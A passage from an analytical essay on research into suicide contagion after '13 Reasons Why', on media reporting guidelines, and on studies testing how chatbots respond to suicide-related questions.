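2. He removed autocorrelation, which is the tendency of a month's figure to depend on the figures just before it. Among boys, a high month tended to follow another high month. Among girls he found no such pattern.
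3. He tested whether April 2017, or April to June as a whole, stood out in what was left.

Among boys, the suicide rate in April was about 0.17 deaths per 100,000 higher than expected. But it was higher by almost the same amount in March, even though the series was available on only one day of that month. There was no significant rise over April to June as a whole. Among girls, the rate was higher than expected in April but not in March, which is the timing that contagion would predict. However, the April rise was not statistically significant.

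Romer concluded that the boys' deaths were hard to attribute to the series. He found the girls' result more suggestive, and thought it might be the net effect of harm to some viewers and benefit to others. The death records can't be used to test that idea, because they show only the net effect.

Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues replied in *Formal Comment* (2020) that both of their models had included the long-term trend and the seasons, whereas Romer's had left out the seasons. They pointed out that he had replicated their main finding, a significant rise in suicides among boys in April. Romer responded in *Reanalysis of the effects of "13 Reasons Why"* (2020) that Holt-Winters forecasting projects only a straight line, so it underestimates an accelerating trend.

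Both sides are right about the models. Bridge and colleagues did include a trend, but it may not have been steep enough.

### How the assumed trend decides the estimate

A calculation with the published averages shows how much depends on this. From January 2013 to March 2017, an average of 116.3 people aged 10 to 17 died by suicide each month. From April to December 2017 the average was 149.6. The middle of the second period falls 30 months after the middle of the first, so if deaths grow by a constant proportion *g* each month, the forecast for the second period is

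forecast = 116.3 × (1 + *g*)³⁰

Using regression, Bridge and colleagues estimated growth before the release at 0.5% a month, with a confidence interval from 0.3% to 0.8%. The table compares those three rates with no growth, without adjusting for seasonal variation.

| Growth per month | Forecast deaths a month | Observed deaths a month | Excess a month | Excess over nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
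| None | 116 | 150 | 33 | 299 |
| 0.3% | 127 | 150 | 22 | 201 |
| 0.5% | 135 | 150 | 15 | 131 |
| 0.8% | 148 | 150 | 2 | 17 |

The observed number of deaths is the same in every row. With a flat forecast, 33 more young people died each month than expected, but with growth of 0.8%, only two more did. All three rising forecasts are compatible with the deaths before the release, but the extra deaths they imply range from about 200 to fewer than 20.

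An excess of 195 deaths implies an average forecast of about 128 deaths a month, close to the row for 0.3%. Romer wrote that the forecast for 2017 was flat. The forecast did allow for some earlier growth, but it was near the low end of what the regression suggested. This may be partly seasonal, because April to December includes the whole summer, when fewer adolescents die by suicide.

The excess in April depends much less on the trend. Even with growth of 0.8% a month, the forecast for April would be 143 deaths, and 190 young people died. Romer's point about the trend therefore seriously weakens the claim of nine months of extra deaths, but it doesn't explain the excess in April. His own analysis found that suicides among boys were unusually high that month even after he removed a steepening trend.

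His method also has a weakness. He fitted the trend to all 60 months, including the nine after the release. If the series raised suicides in those months, the fitted curve would rise too, and subtracting it would remove part of the effect. The 20% rise from 2016 to 2017 poses the same problem, since nine months of 2017 came after the release. By contrast, Bridge and colleagues based their forecast only on earlier months, so any acceleration in suicides for unrelated reasons would count as an effect of the series.

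Researchers could tell which kind of error is worse if they knew the true answer in advance, and they have occasionally been able to check interrupted time series designs this way. Felton cites a test by Baicker and Svoronos, who applied the design to data from a randomised study of health insurance in Oregon. It produced large, statistically significant estimates in the wrong direction.

### The rise in March

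The trend cannot explain why March was as high as April. Bridge and colleagues attribute the March rise to the trailers and advertisements that Netflix aimed at young people that month. They had planned for this problem by running the regression three times, counting March as before the release, counting it as after the release, and leaving it out. The results were consistent, which shows that the April jump does not depend on how one classifies March but does not explain what raised suicides in March.

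A trailer is unlikely to have had as large an effect as 13 hours of drama. Romer adds that Google searches about suicide did not rise noticeably until 6 April. He also cites Twitter data from Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues, but those data begin on 1 April, so they don't cover March. The search data are better evidence, and they make the advertising explanation unlikely. Something unrelated to the series probably raised suicides in March, and it could have continued into April.

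Netflix made a related objection in AFP's *'13 Reasons Why' linked to uptick in US adolescent suicides* (2019), saying that teenage suicide rates had been rising for years, with increases among girls in November 2016 and March 2017, before the series came out. Netflix had an interest in the answer, but the point is fair. If the monthly figures often jump for no known reason, a jump in April is weaker evidence that the series had an effect.

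Romer had suggested that weekly figures might separate the March rise from any effect of the release, and he later obtained them for 2013 to 2018. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Seasonal changes in adolescent suicide explain controversial 13 Reasons Why findings* (2022) reports his conclusion that the apparent effect disappears after allowing for the usual spring rise. *Trends and Seasonality of Emergency Department Visits and Hospitalizations for Suicidality* also found a spring rise in American children's and adolescents' hospital visits for suicidal thoughts and behaviour. From 2016 to 2021, these visits were 15% more frequent in April than in January, and 37% less frequent in July.

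But the two earlier studies had already adjusted for the seasons, so seasonality could explain the excess they found only if their models underestimated the usual spring rise or the rise in 2017 was unusually large. It is plausible that Bridge and colleagues underestimated the usual rise, because they had only four complete earlier springs to estimate it from. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues had 18, although a pattern averaged over 18 years could miss a spring rise that had recently grown. Romer had also changed his position, having written in 2020 that he could see no seasonal cycle in the monthly figures after removing the trend and autocorrelation.

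The argument continued in letters to the editor. Niederkrotenthaler, Tran and colleagues (2024) maintained that Romer had given no valid reason to doubt the earlier findings. Romer (2023) repeated that the deviation among males was almost as strong in the month before the release as in the month after it.

### Evidence from other countries

Guinovart, Cobo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality*, reviewed five studies of suicide deaths after the show's release. Three found a rise of roughly 20% among adolescents, and two, both by Romer, found no effect. Counting three against two would be misleading, because four of the five use American national records and one of those is a reanalysis of another. Since the American studies cover largely the same deaths, analysts could dispute their results indefinitely. Guinovart and colleagues concluded that the research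 as a whole had not established a causal relationship.

The fifth study, by Sinyor and colleagues, found that 264 people under 30 died by suicide in Ontario, Canada, in the nine months after the release, about 40 more than expected. This is weaker independent support for an effect of the show than it first appears, because the rise was about as steep among people in their twenties as among teenagers. An effect of a drama about high-school students should be strongest among teenagers, and the American studies found no clear rise among people in their twenties.

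*Demographic Risk Factors for Suicide among Youths in The Netherlands* found no increase in youth suicides in March and April 2017. This is weak evidence against a large worldwide effect, because so few young people in the Netherlands die by suicide each month that even a 30% rise would mean only a handful of extra deaths.

### Why boys and not girls?

Bridge and colleagues suggest that the series might have affected boys because they could identify with Hannah's distress or with a male classmate who attempts suicide at the end of the series. They also note that boys account for most suicide deaths at these ages, so an effect on them is easier to detect in death records.

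The last reason is sound and applies to any study of this kind. The explanation based on the classmate is weaker, because Bridge and colleagues proposed it after seeing the results. They had predicted a larger effect on girls, and the boy's attempt is much less prominent in the story.

Neither side disputes that suicides among American boys were unusually high in April 2017. The series may plausibly have contributed, but this is far from proven because the March figure was equally high, and the estimate of 195 deaths is too fragile to use as a count of lives lost. The death records don't show that the series was safe, either. Only about 36 girls aged 10 to 17 died by suicide in an average month before the release, so even a 20% rise would have meant about seven more deaths, which could easily go unnoticed in monthly figures. Non-fatal self-harm is far more common among girls, and Felton found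 a rise in their emergency visits.

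## 13 Reasons Why and non-fatal self-harm

Hospital records might show an effect on girls that is too small to detect in suicide deaths, because attempts far outnumber deaths. *Emergency department visits for self-harm in adolescents* (Sinyor, Mallia and colleagues, 2021) cites estimates of about 20 non-fatal suicide attempts for every death in the general population and perhaps 200 among adolescents.

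A 14% rise in suicides among American girls aged 10 to 19 would mean fewer than ten extra deaths a month, too few to distinguish from chance. Emergency departments could expect about 9,200 visits for self-harm by these girls in April 2017, so a 14% rise would add about 1,300. Forecasts of those visits were typically wrong by about 400, so an increase of 1,300 would stand out.

### Felton's estimate

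Felton used a national sample of emergency departments that covers about 30 million visits a year to estimate the monthly number of visits for intentional self-harm by girls aged 10 to 19, starting in January 2006. Very few of these visits ended in death (0.28% in April 2017).

In April 2017, the first full month after the release, girls made 10,460 visits. The forecast was 9,163, so the estimated effect is 1,297 extra visits, or 14%. The 95% confidence interval is 634 to 1,965 visits, or 6.5% to 23%. Visits were also well above the forecast in May, but close to it in June and July.

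Boys' visits stayed near their forecast, although the studies of deaths had found the clearest rise among boys. Felton sees this as the familiar pattern in which men die by suicide more often than women but women attempt it more often. But that pattern doesn't explain why boys' visits didn't rise if the series was leading more boys to kill themselves. This is a further reason to doubt that the series had that effect.

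### Removing the trend and the seasons

Romer's main objection to the study of deaths was that its forecast missed a rising trend. Hospital visits were also rising steeply. *National Trends in Mental Health-Related Emergency Department Visits Among Youth, 2011-2020* found that suicide-related visits grew from 0.9% to 4.2% of all American children's emergency visits over that decade.

Felton dealt with this by differencing the data. He took the change in visits from one month to the next and subtracted the change between the same two months a year earlier:

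differenced value = (this month − last month) − (same month last year − the month before it)

Suppose visits fell from 100 in March to 95 in April last year, and rose from 120 to 130 over the same months this year. The differenced value for this April is this year's change minus last year's, or 10 − (−5) = 15. This subtraction removes any steady rise and any seasonal pattern that repeats every year. The model forecasts the differenced series, and reversing the subtractions turns its forecast back into a number of visits.

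Girls' visits usually decline from March to April. The forecast for 2017 implied a decline of 287, but visits rose by 1,010. The only other year with a rise was 2013.

The month before the release is less of a problem here than in the studies of deaths. Visits rose from February to March 2017, but they do in most years. Felton also started the forecast from each month from October 2016 to March 2017, and the figures for April and May hardly changed. If trailers did raise visits in March, that should have raised the forecast for April and made the excess look smaller.

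### Choosing the model on other data

A researcher who tries many models on one series may pick one that happens to fit the random ups and downs in the data. This overfitting makes forecasts look more precise than they are. To avoid it, Felton compared types of model on a different series, monthly suicide deaths in the whole American population. ARIMA models, which predict each month from recent months and recent forecast errors, performed best, and adding economic data did not improve them. He then used only ARIMA models on the girls' visits.

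Felton (2023) chose suicide deaths because he thought their trend and seasonal pattern were similar to those of the visits. However, he notes in his *Online Supplement for "13 Reasons Why Probably Increased Emergency Room Visits"* that suicides are usually higher in summer, when girls' self-harm visits are lowest. The choice probably mattered little, because he got very similar estimates when he used the first half of the girls' data to choose the model's exact form.

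### Conformal prediction intervals

Ordinary prediction intervals rely on the model being correct. Felton used conformal prediction intervals instead, which depend on how large the model's errors have actually been. The procedure tests one possible figure for April 2017 at a time:

1. Add the figure to the series as if it were the number of visits in April.
2. Refit the model to the whole series and note the size of its error in every month.
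3. Find the share of months, April included, with an error at least as large as April's.
4. Keep the figure if that share is above 5%.

The remaining figures form the 95% interval for what would have happened without the series. Felton illustrates this with a shorter period of 62 months.

| Possible figure for April | Months with an error at least as large | Share | Keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,300 | 39 | 63% | Yes |
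| 9,700 | 19 | 31% | Yes |
| 9,900 | 8 | 13% | Yes |
| 11,000 | 1 (April itself) | 2% | No |

The main analysis used 123 months. When he tested the real number of visits, 10,460, April's error was the largest of them all.

These conformal intervals are valid even if the model is wrong, provided that its errors would have stayed about the same size after March 2017 if Netflix had not released the series. With monthly data, that guarantee is also only approximate. The intervals were almost identical to the ordinary ones, so they barely changed the result. In one alternative version, he fitted the model to half of the months and compared errors in blocks of four months. In that version, 13% of the blocks had errors at least as large as the block containing April. It discards a lot of data, but it shows that the result is weaker under some reasonable choices.

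### Placebo tests

In Felton's placebo tests on men and women aged 40 to 65, visits in April 2017 fell within the expected range. Boys' visits did too, but boys are a poor placebo group because many of them may have watched the show. Visits by all three groups were easier to predict than girls' visits, so the tests were fairly easy to pass.

He then tried a harder test on the girls' own data, forecasting each of the 61 months before the release from the months before it. About three of the 61 should have fallen outside a correct 95% interval, but seven did, including August 2014, when Robin Williams died. The intervals are therefore somewhat too narrow, and the true uncertainty is wider than 634 to 1,965.

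Felton says his estimate is probably biased, but he thinks the bias is small, mainly because the errors in these tests nearly cancelled out, averaging about 6.5 visits when August 2014 is left out. No error was as large as the one for April 2017. The two-month duration also supports his view, because visits would probably not have dropped back to the forecast level in June if the forecast had missed an accelerating trend.

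Another check gave weaker support. Felton compared the change in girls' visits from March to April with the change in each of the other groups. The difference in April 2017 was near the 95th percentile of the earlier months, so a difference that large had appeared by chance in about one month in 20.

Statistically significant estimates from noisy data can also exaggerate an effect, because only estimates that happen to be large reach significance. In Felton's simulations, this exaggeration was a serious concern only if the true effect was a rise of less than about 4%.

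### Method, recording and help-seeking

The best evidence for imitation after Williams's death was a steep rise in deaths by the reported method. Felton looked for a similar rise in the share of girls' self-harm visits that involved the method shown in the series. Out of 144 months, April 2017 had the eighth-highest share and May 2017 the 21st-highest. April and May were the two highest months of the year only in 2017.

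This is consistent with imitation, but it is much weaker than the evidence after Williams's death. The share varied from year to year for reasons unrelated to the series, probably including the yearly change of hospitals. In Ontario, Sinyor and colleagues found no significant rise in visits involving that method.

Doctors who had heard about the series might also have become more likely to record injuries as intentional. If so, recorded accidents should have fallen, but accidental injuries of the kind shown in the series were more common than in 2016. Felton takes this as a sign that doctors recorded some self-harm as accidental, which would make his estimate too low. But these injuries were already unusually common in January, so the increase may have had another cause.

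A change in who went to hospital is harder to rule out. If the series led girls who would have harmed themselves anyway to seek treatment, visits would rise without any rise in self-harm. Felton accepts that this could explain part of his result. It is unlikely to explain most of it, because Sinyor and colleagues found no rise in outpatient mental health visits in Ontario, and a general increase in help-seeking should have raised those too.

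### Flaws in the records

Felton had to drop 8% to 19% of each year's records because they lacked the patient's age or sex or the month of the visit. The survey draws a new sample of hospitals each year. In October 2015, American hospitals also switched to a new system of diagnostic codes, which staff took time to learn.

The timing of these problems makes them poor explanations for the rise. The sample included the same hospitals in March and April 2017, and the codes had changed 18 months earlier. Felton also added six kinds of artificial error to thousands of simulated series, and the average estimate was never off by more than about 1%. He acknowledges that this result is reassuring only if real recording errors resemble the simulated ones.

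This is stronger evidence of harm than the studies of deaths provide. The series more likely than not caused a temporary rise in girls' hospital visits, though the size of the rise is less certain than the published interval implies.

### The effect of the release and the effect of watching

Felton estimated the effect of releasing the series rather than the effect of watching it. A girl who never saw an episode might harm herself after a friend who had watched it did, or after posts about the series led to conversations about self-harm at school. The release effect includes visits that resulted from watching or from these indirect routes, minus any visits that the series prevented.

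That is the right quantity for a company deciding whether to release a series. But a parent deciding whether a daughter should watch it needs to know the effect of watching, which cannot be estimated from national totals. Dividing the 1,297 visits by the number of viewers would not give that effect either, because some of the girls who went to hospital may not have watched.

Even records of who watched would not fully solve the problem. Suppose, using invented figures, that the release raises viewers' risk of self-harm from 2% to 3%, and that talk among friends raises non-viewers' risk from 2% to 2.5%. Comparing the two groups gives a relative risk of 1.2, although the release made viewers' risk 1.5 times what it would have been without it. The comparison also leaves out the harm to non-viewers.

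### Other hospital studies

The Ontario study is the best independent check, because it used records from the whole province rather than a changing sample of hospitals. Sinyor and colleagues predicted in advance that visits for self-harm would rise in the three months after the release, with the largest rise among 10- to 19-year-olds. The rise was barely statistically significant in that age group and not significant among people aged 20 to 45. It was clearer among females than males.

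The size of the rise is uncertain because the paper's figures appear inconsistent. It reports 75 extra visits over the three months, a rise of 6.4%, but 75 is only about 2% of the 3,577 visits in those months. The 75 is probably a monthly figure. If so, visits by 10- to 19-year-olds rose by about 14%, much like Felton's estimate for American girls. If not, they rose by about 4%.

The study also shows that a simple comparison with the previous year would be misleading. There were 633 more visits in those three months than in the same months of 2016, with large increases in every age group. But according to the forecasting model, most of that increase was due to the existing trend.

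An earlier and much smaller study, *Suicide attempt admissions from a single children's hospital* (Cooper, Bard and colleagues, 2018), examined 775 admissions for self-harm at a hospital in Oklahoma from January 2012 to October 2017. Admissions after the show's release were higher than the study's model predicted. But the hospital averaged only 11 admissions a month, and the number had been growing by about 2.4% a month, or a third each year. The model followed this growth with a flexible curve, which can be badly wrong when extended beyond the data. The best-fitting model also included a lasting shift after the release, whereas Felton found that the effect had gone by June.

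Le, Jawad and colleagues (2022), in *Examination of U.S. national rates of emergency department visits and hospitalizations*, found increases in visits and admissions for depression and suicidal behaviour, especially among girls, Black youth and 10- to 17-year-olds. They used the same emergency sample as Felton, along with hospital admissions, so this is not independent confirmation. Their data began in 2016, so they had only 15 months before the series' release from which to estimate the seasonal pattern. They also found increases among boys aged six to nine, few of whom are likely to have watched, so something besides the series was probably raising the numbers.

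### Reviews of fictional suicides

Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues (2021) wrote *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide* in response to Ferguson's earlier meta-analysis, which had found no contagion from fiction. They objected that Ferguson had pooled experiments with population studies, and deaths with symptoms of depression, and had left out several key studies. Their review included 12 studies. They judged four to be at moderate risk of bias and the other eight at serious risk.

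| Outcome | Studies at moderate risk of bias | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Suicides | 2 | 1.18 (1.09–1.27) |
| Suicide attempts | 2 | 1.33 (0.84–2.09) |

Both studies of suicides are about *13 Reasons Why*, so the first row provides little evidence about fiction in general. Two of the reviewers had led those studies. The second row combines Cooper's hospital study with a study of a 1996 episode of the British hospital drama *Casualty*, and its interval ranges from a modest fall in attempts to a doubling. Adding the four weaker studies of attempts gives a rate ratio of 1.25 (1.07 to 1.47), but publication bias may have affected this result. The search ended in April 2021, too early to include the hospital studies by Felton and by Sinyor and colleagues.

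### Viewers who stopped and viewers who finished

Hospital totals cannot show which viewers a series harms or helps. Guinovart and colleagues reviewed 27 studies of *13 Reasons Why* and found reports of less stigma and more willingness to seek help, but also of worse suicidal ideation among vulnerable viewers. Researchers can use surveys to look for both kinds of effect, but people choose what they watch and when to stop, which makes it hard to tell whether the series caused the differences.

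Arendt, Scherr and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating harmful and helpful effects of watching season 2*, surveyed Americans aged 18 to 29 shortly before the second season came out in May 2018 and again about a month after. Of the 729 people who completed both surveys, 290 watched none of the season, 225 watched some and 214 watched all of it. The researchers adjusted for people's earlier answers and for characteristics such as age and education.

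At the second survey, those who stopped partway scored about a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale of suicidal thoughts than the other two groups. They were also less optimistic about the future. Among students, whom the researchers treated as a higher-risk group, those who finished the season reported less self-harm and fewer suicidal thoughts than those who had not watched it.

Arendt and colleagues suggest that vulnerable viewers stopped because the story distressed them, while those who reached the hopeful ending drew strength from it. Selective viewing could produce the same pattern even if the series affected no one. In an invented group of 4,000 people, 20% of those in distress harm themselves over the following month, compared with 2% of everyone else. Half of the group start the series, and distressed viewers are more likely to stop watching.

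| | In distress | Not in distress | Harm themselves | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not watch | 500 | 1,500 | 130 | 6.5% |
| Stopped partway | 400 | 600 | 92 | 9.2% |
| Finished | 100 | 900 | 38 | 3.8% |

The risk among all viewers combined is 130 in 2,000, the same as among non-viewers, even though the series seems to harm those who stop watching and protect those who finish. Combining the two groups of viewers removes the bias from stopping, but in real data people who start a series may also differ from those who never do.

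Adjusting for earlier distress helps only if the survey measured it well. The first survey asked whether people had ever harmed themselves, and the second asked about the past month. The adjustment therefore couldn't distinguish someone who had self-harmed the week before the season came out from someone who had last done so at 15. Taken at face value, the results also imply that finishing the season cut students' odds of self-harm by roughly three-quarters, which is hard to believe of a television series.

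Arendt and colleagues also compared the viewing groups after matching people on measured characteristics. Finishers still had fewer suicidal thoughts than those who had stopped. But the difference between those who stopped and those who never watched, which matters most for the claim of harm, was no longer statistically significant. The findings may not apply to the first season, because the second had no comparable suicide scene and more examples of characters overcoming a crisis.

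How researchers recruit people can bias a survey in either direction. Arendt and colleagues describe an earlier survey in which adolescents with previous suicidal ideation more often reported that it had eased than worsened after the first season. That survey included only people who had watched the whole season, so it missed anyone who had stopped because it upset them. Hong and colleagues (2019), in *13 Reasons Why: Viewing Patterns and Perceived Impact Among Youths at Risk of Suicide*, questioned 87 young people who had come to a psychiatric emergency department, about half of whom had watched at least one episode. Roughly a quarter of the 87 believed the series had increased their risk, according to Sinyor and colleagues. This survey had the opposite bias, because it was less likely to include anyone the series had kept out of crisis.

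Random assignment would avoid these problems. The sociologist Anna Mueller told WHYY, in *Does watching '13 Reasons Why' help some viewers?*, that such an experiment would be unethical because there was already enough evidence that the series could harm some people. Uhls, Felt and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Viewership of Season 3 of "13 Reasons Why"*, nevertheless randomly assigned lower-risk adolescents to watch the third season or not. Of the 157 who completed the trial, 51 did not follow their assignment. The researchers regrouped these participants by what they had actually watched, which brought back the self-selection that randomisation was meant to remove. Keeping everyone in their assigned group would have avoided this but would have made any effect look smaller. To protect participants, the researchers also excluded anyone who said they had seriously considered suicide,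 so even with perfect compliance the trial could not have shown how the series affects the viewers of most concern.

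## Reporting guidelines, from the Vienna subway to chatbots

Studies of celebrity suicides and of *13 Reasons Why* test whether deaths rise after risky coverage. If they do, more careful coverage should prevent some deaths, and guidelines for journalists make it possible to test that. Researchers now judge chatbots by rules drawn partly from these guidelines, so it matters how well the guidelines work for newspapers and which of them make sense in a conversation.

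### The Vienna subway

Suicides on the Vienna subway rose from 1984 to mid-1987, while newspapers often covered them sensationally. The Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention then issued guidelines to the press and urged editors to play down such deaths or leave them out. Both the amount and the quality of the coverage changed.

The psychiatrists Elmar Etzersdorfer and Gernot Sonneck counted suicides and attempts on the subway together. *Strategies for Reducing Suicide at Railroads* reports 19 in the first half of 1987 and three in the second, a fall of 84%. If the risk had been the same all year, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. An earlier paper by Sonneck and colleagues found a 75% fall that lasted five years. *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots*, a 2013 review, reports that the numbers stayed low after that.

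The fall was real, but the guidelines may not explain all of it. Experts stepped in because the numbers were unusually high, and such numbers tend to drop back even without intervention. The rise had begun only in 1984, so a return to the level of the early 1980s would look much like an effect of the guidelines. Sonneck and colleagues also found no significant link between clusters of subway suicides and newspaper reports. If the reports had set off the deaths, the deaths should have clustered after them, although such a link would be hard to detect with so few cases. However, a natural drop after one bad half-year doesn't explain why the numbers stayed low for so long.

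The subway figures also can't show whether people who would have died there died in some other way instead, but national figures can, at least roughly. The Vienna group later ran an interrupted time series on yearly suicides across Austria and estimated 81 fewer a year after the guidelines (95% confidence interval 13 to 149), a fall of around 4% from about 2,000 a year. The drop on the subway from 19 cases to three in half a year comes to only about 32 a year, and some of those people survived their attempts. If the national estimate is right, most of the people whose deaths the guidelines prevented would not have died on the subway, and a switch to other methods did not cancel the benefit.

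The group also divided Austria into three areas according to how widely people read the cooperating newspapers. The national effect came mainly from the area where those papers had the most readers. One would expect this pattern if the guidelines worked, and it is the best part of the national evidence. But Austria's suicide rate had already peaked in the mid-1980s, and it kept falling for many years. In a model with a break in 1987, the estimated effect of the guidelines includes the effect of anything else that changed the trend that year. Comparing the areas removes this problem only if suicides would have fallen at the same pace in all three without the guidelines, and areas with different newspapers probably differ in other ways.

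The guidelines probably helped on the Vienna subway. The evidence that they helped across Austria is weaker, and one country's experience needs support from elsewhere.

### Changes in reporting and changes in deaths

In 2006 the review *Media Guidelines on the Reporting of Suicide* found too little evidence to say whether guidelines changed what journalists did, let alone whether they changed suicide rates. Twenty years later, only the question about journalists has a reasonably clear answer.

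*Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) pooled 15 evaluations of media guidelines from 11 countries. In most of them, coders read news stories from before and after the release of guidelines and recorded whether each story followed each recommendation. Stories published after the release were 1.33 times as likely to leave out the suicide method (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 1.53). If half of stories left it out before, about two-thirds would afterwards. Stories were also 1.56 times as likely to include accurate facts about suicide and its prevention, and 1.16 times as likely to avoid reducing a death to a single cause. Most estimates for the other recommendations also showed improvement, but they were often imprecise.

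All these studies compare one period with another, so other changes in the news business could account for some of the improvement. One South Korean study compared online news from early 2004 and early 2013, and much besides the guidelines changed between those dates. Six of the 15 studies also describe no effort to bring the guidelines to journalists' attention.

A Toronto study shows how much reporting can change and how hard the change is to interpret. In November 2015, suicide prevention experts began a campaign of forums, talks and informal discussions with Canadian journalists, and in 2018 they released updated guidelines. *Changes in Media Reporting Quality and Suicides Following National Media Engagement* (Sinyor, Ekstein and colleagues, 2024) compared 450 articles from the six years before the campaign with 218 from the three years after its main activities.

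| Feature of the article | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Names the method in the text | 52.7% | 17.9% |
| Describes the method in detail | 12.0% | 17.0% |
| Shows a photo of the person who died | 17.1% | 0.5% |
| Gives a simplistic reason for suicide | 8.7% | 20.6% |
| Lists community resources | 1.1% | 28.0% |
| Lists warning signs | 0.9% | 34.9% |

Most of these changes are large and in the right direction. But simplistic explanations became more common, and detailed descriptions of methods may have too, though that rise could be due to chance. The share of articles about a particular person's death or suicidality also fell, from 78% before the campaign to 34% afterwards. Journalists have less reason to name a method or print a photo of someone who died when they write about public policy, so some of the improvement may reflect different news rather than more careful reporting.

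The guidelines' recommendations matter too. Canadian journalists released their own guidelines in 2014, which denied that news reports lead to imitation and advised reporters to "cover suicides the same way they cover murders". Sinyor and colleagues found no immediate reduction in harmful content after the release.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. The Toronto area averaged 70 suicides a month before the campaign's main activities had ended and 62 afterwards. After Sinyor and colleagues adjusted for population, prices and unemployment, the estimated fall was 5.4 deaths a month, which was not statistically significant. The standard error implies a range from about 12 fewer deaths a month to one more. The later period also includes the first 20 months or so of the COVID-19 pandemic, and this kind of adjustment can't fully remove the pandemic's effect. The pandemic is also a likely reason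 why higher unemployment went with fewer suicides in their model, the opposite of what most research finds.

Even guidelines that work well might not produce a visible fall in suicides. Suppose two celebrity suicides a year each raise suicides in Toronto by 13% for a month, and better reporting halves the rise. This would prevent about nine deaths a year out of 840, while chance alone could easily move the yearly total by 50 in either direction. As Scotti Requena and colleagues point out, most guidelines are meant to prevent an increase, and it is hard to show that an increase would otherwise have happened.

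Only three of their 15 studies measured suicides, one from Austria and two from Canada, and they drew no firm conclusion from those three. Their method could not have shown whether the guidelines reduced suicides, because it only compared the average suicide rate before the guidelines with the average afterwards. In Austria, that meant comparing 17 years with 18 and counting all of the country's long decline in suicides as an effect of the guidelines. Stack (2020) is more sceptical, noting that studies of guidelines often fail to find the expected fall in suicides and that there is little evidence that listing sources of help prevents suicides.

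Guidelines are worth using because they cost little and are unlikely to do harm, and because there are good independent reasons to leave out suicide methods. But a newspaper or chatbot following them does not prove that fewer people are dying.

### Which rules suit a conversation

The World Health Organization published its first international guidelines on reporting suicide in 2000. The current edition, which it produced in 2023 with the International Association for Suicide Prevention, contains 14 recommendations.

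Several of the guidelines apply to a chatbot almost unchanged. It should not describe methods or places, because Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found that suicides by a celebrity's method rise by about 30% after the news reports the method. It should also not romanticise suicide or present it as a solution. It should give accurate facts, talk about ways of coping and tell people where to find help. When a user asks about a celebrity's suicide, a chatbot does much the same job as a newspaper, so the advice to take special care with such deaths and not to blame a single cause also applies.

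Even the rule about methods needs some adjustment for chatbots. A newspaper can avoid the subject, but clinicians encourage people in immediate danger to put distance between themselves and anything they might use. A chatbot may therefore have to raise the subject without giving any information that would help the person carry out an attempt.

Other recommendations concern decisions that only a publisher makes, such as what to put on the front page, which photographs to print and how to interview a bereaved family. The advice not to repeat suicide stories unduly may even be wrong for a conversation, where returning to the subject can be a way to check that someone is safe. Under the guidelines, journalists also should not report the contents of a suicide note. A chatbot is more likely to be asked to help write one, which is a sign of danger, so it should respond to the person as well as be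 discreet about the text.

The biggest difference is that a chatbot, unlike a newspaper, can ask questions when someone hints at suicide without saying so. A chatbot that follows only the rules for journalists could avoid every subject those rules forbid, give a helpline number and never find out whether the user was in danger.

Saltz and Leibowicz describe a widely used approach to suicide prevention called Question, Persuade, Refer (QPR), which trains members of the public to ask directly whether someone is thinking of suicide, persuade them to accept help and direct them to it. Clinicians often use the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a set of questions that separates a wish to be dead from active thoughts of suicide, a plan and an intention to act, and the right response depends on the answers.

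### Whether asking does harm

Anyone who takes the Werther effect seriously may worry that asking someone directly about suicide could give them the idea or make it seem normal. Researchers have tested this more rigorously than almost anything else in the field, because they can randomly assign people to be asked or not.

In 2005 Madelyn Gould and colleagues reported a trial with 2,342 high-school students in New York State. Half completed a survey with questions about suicidal thoughts and behaviour, and half completed the same survey without those questions. Two days later, 4.7% of the students who had been asked about suicide reported having had suicidal thoughts since the first survey, compared with 3.9% of the others. Chance could easily explain that difference, and the two groups were equally distressed. Students with depression or a previous suicide attempt were no worse off for having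 answered the questions. The trial could not rule out a small increase, of perhaps two percentage points. But in 2014 Dazzi and colleagues reviewed 13 studies and found none in which asking about suicide significantly increased suicidal thoughts, and some signs that asking helped.

This is good evidence that a researcher or clinician can ask a direct question safely, but weaker evidence about chatbots. Participants in these studies typically answered a fixed set of questions with trained staff nearby, whereas a chatbot may ask a dozen times in an evening with nobody to hand the user over to. How it asks and how it responds to the answer could matter as much as the question. Still, there is no good reason to suppose that avoiding the subject is safer, and a chatbot that never asks will miss people who only hint.

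### Tests of what chatbots say

Tests of chatbots resemble the studies in which coders scored newspaper articles. Researchers send prepared messages or simulate a user, then score the replies against rules. Early tests focused on whether a chatbot withheld dangerous information and offered a source of help. In 2025 Pichowicz and colleagues tested 29 commercial mental-health chatbots with simulated users at risk of suicide. None met the study's criteria for an adequate response, and one of the faults was failing to provide emergency contact information.

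In the same year, McBain and colleagues examined 9,000 responses from GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to questions about suicide that clinicians had ranked by risk. How often the chatbots answered was in line with the clinicians' rankings for the least and most dangerous questions, but not for those in between.

#### The same model in an app and outside it

McBain's team then tested whether a model's answers depend on how a user reaches it. Most people use a company's own app or website, but other businesses build products on the same models through a programming interface, which may lack the app's extra safeguards. In March 2026 the team put 30 questions to GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Scout, 100 times each by both routes.

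*Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* reports how often the 30,000 responses answered directly. For the questions that clinicians considered most dangerous, 4.6% of responses through the apps were direct answers, compared with 24.8% through the programming interface. For the next most dangerous group, the figures were 48.4% and 80.1%. A companion app or a game built on a well-known model may therefore answer dangerous questions directly much more often than that model's own app does. The programming interface figures are probably close to the worst case, because the researchers gave the models no instructions through it and many developers add their own.

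The overall rate of direct answers, 69.8%, is a poor measure of safety. Some of the 30 questions asked for facts about suicide rates or advice on coping with suicidal thoughts. Users need direct answers to those questions, but the study would have counted a refusal as the more cautious response. The results by level of risk are therefore more useful than the totals for each company.

#### Noticing danger without asking about it

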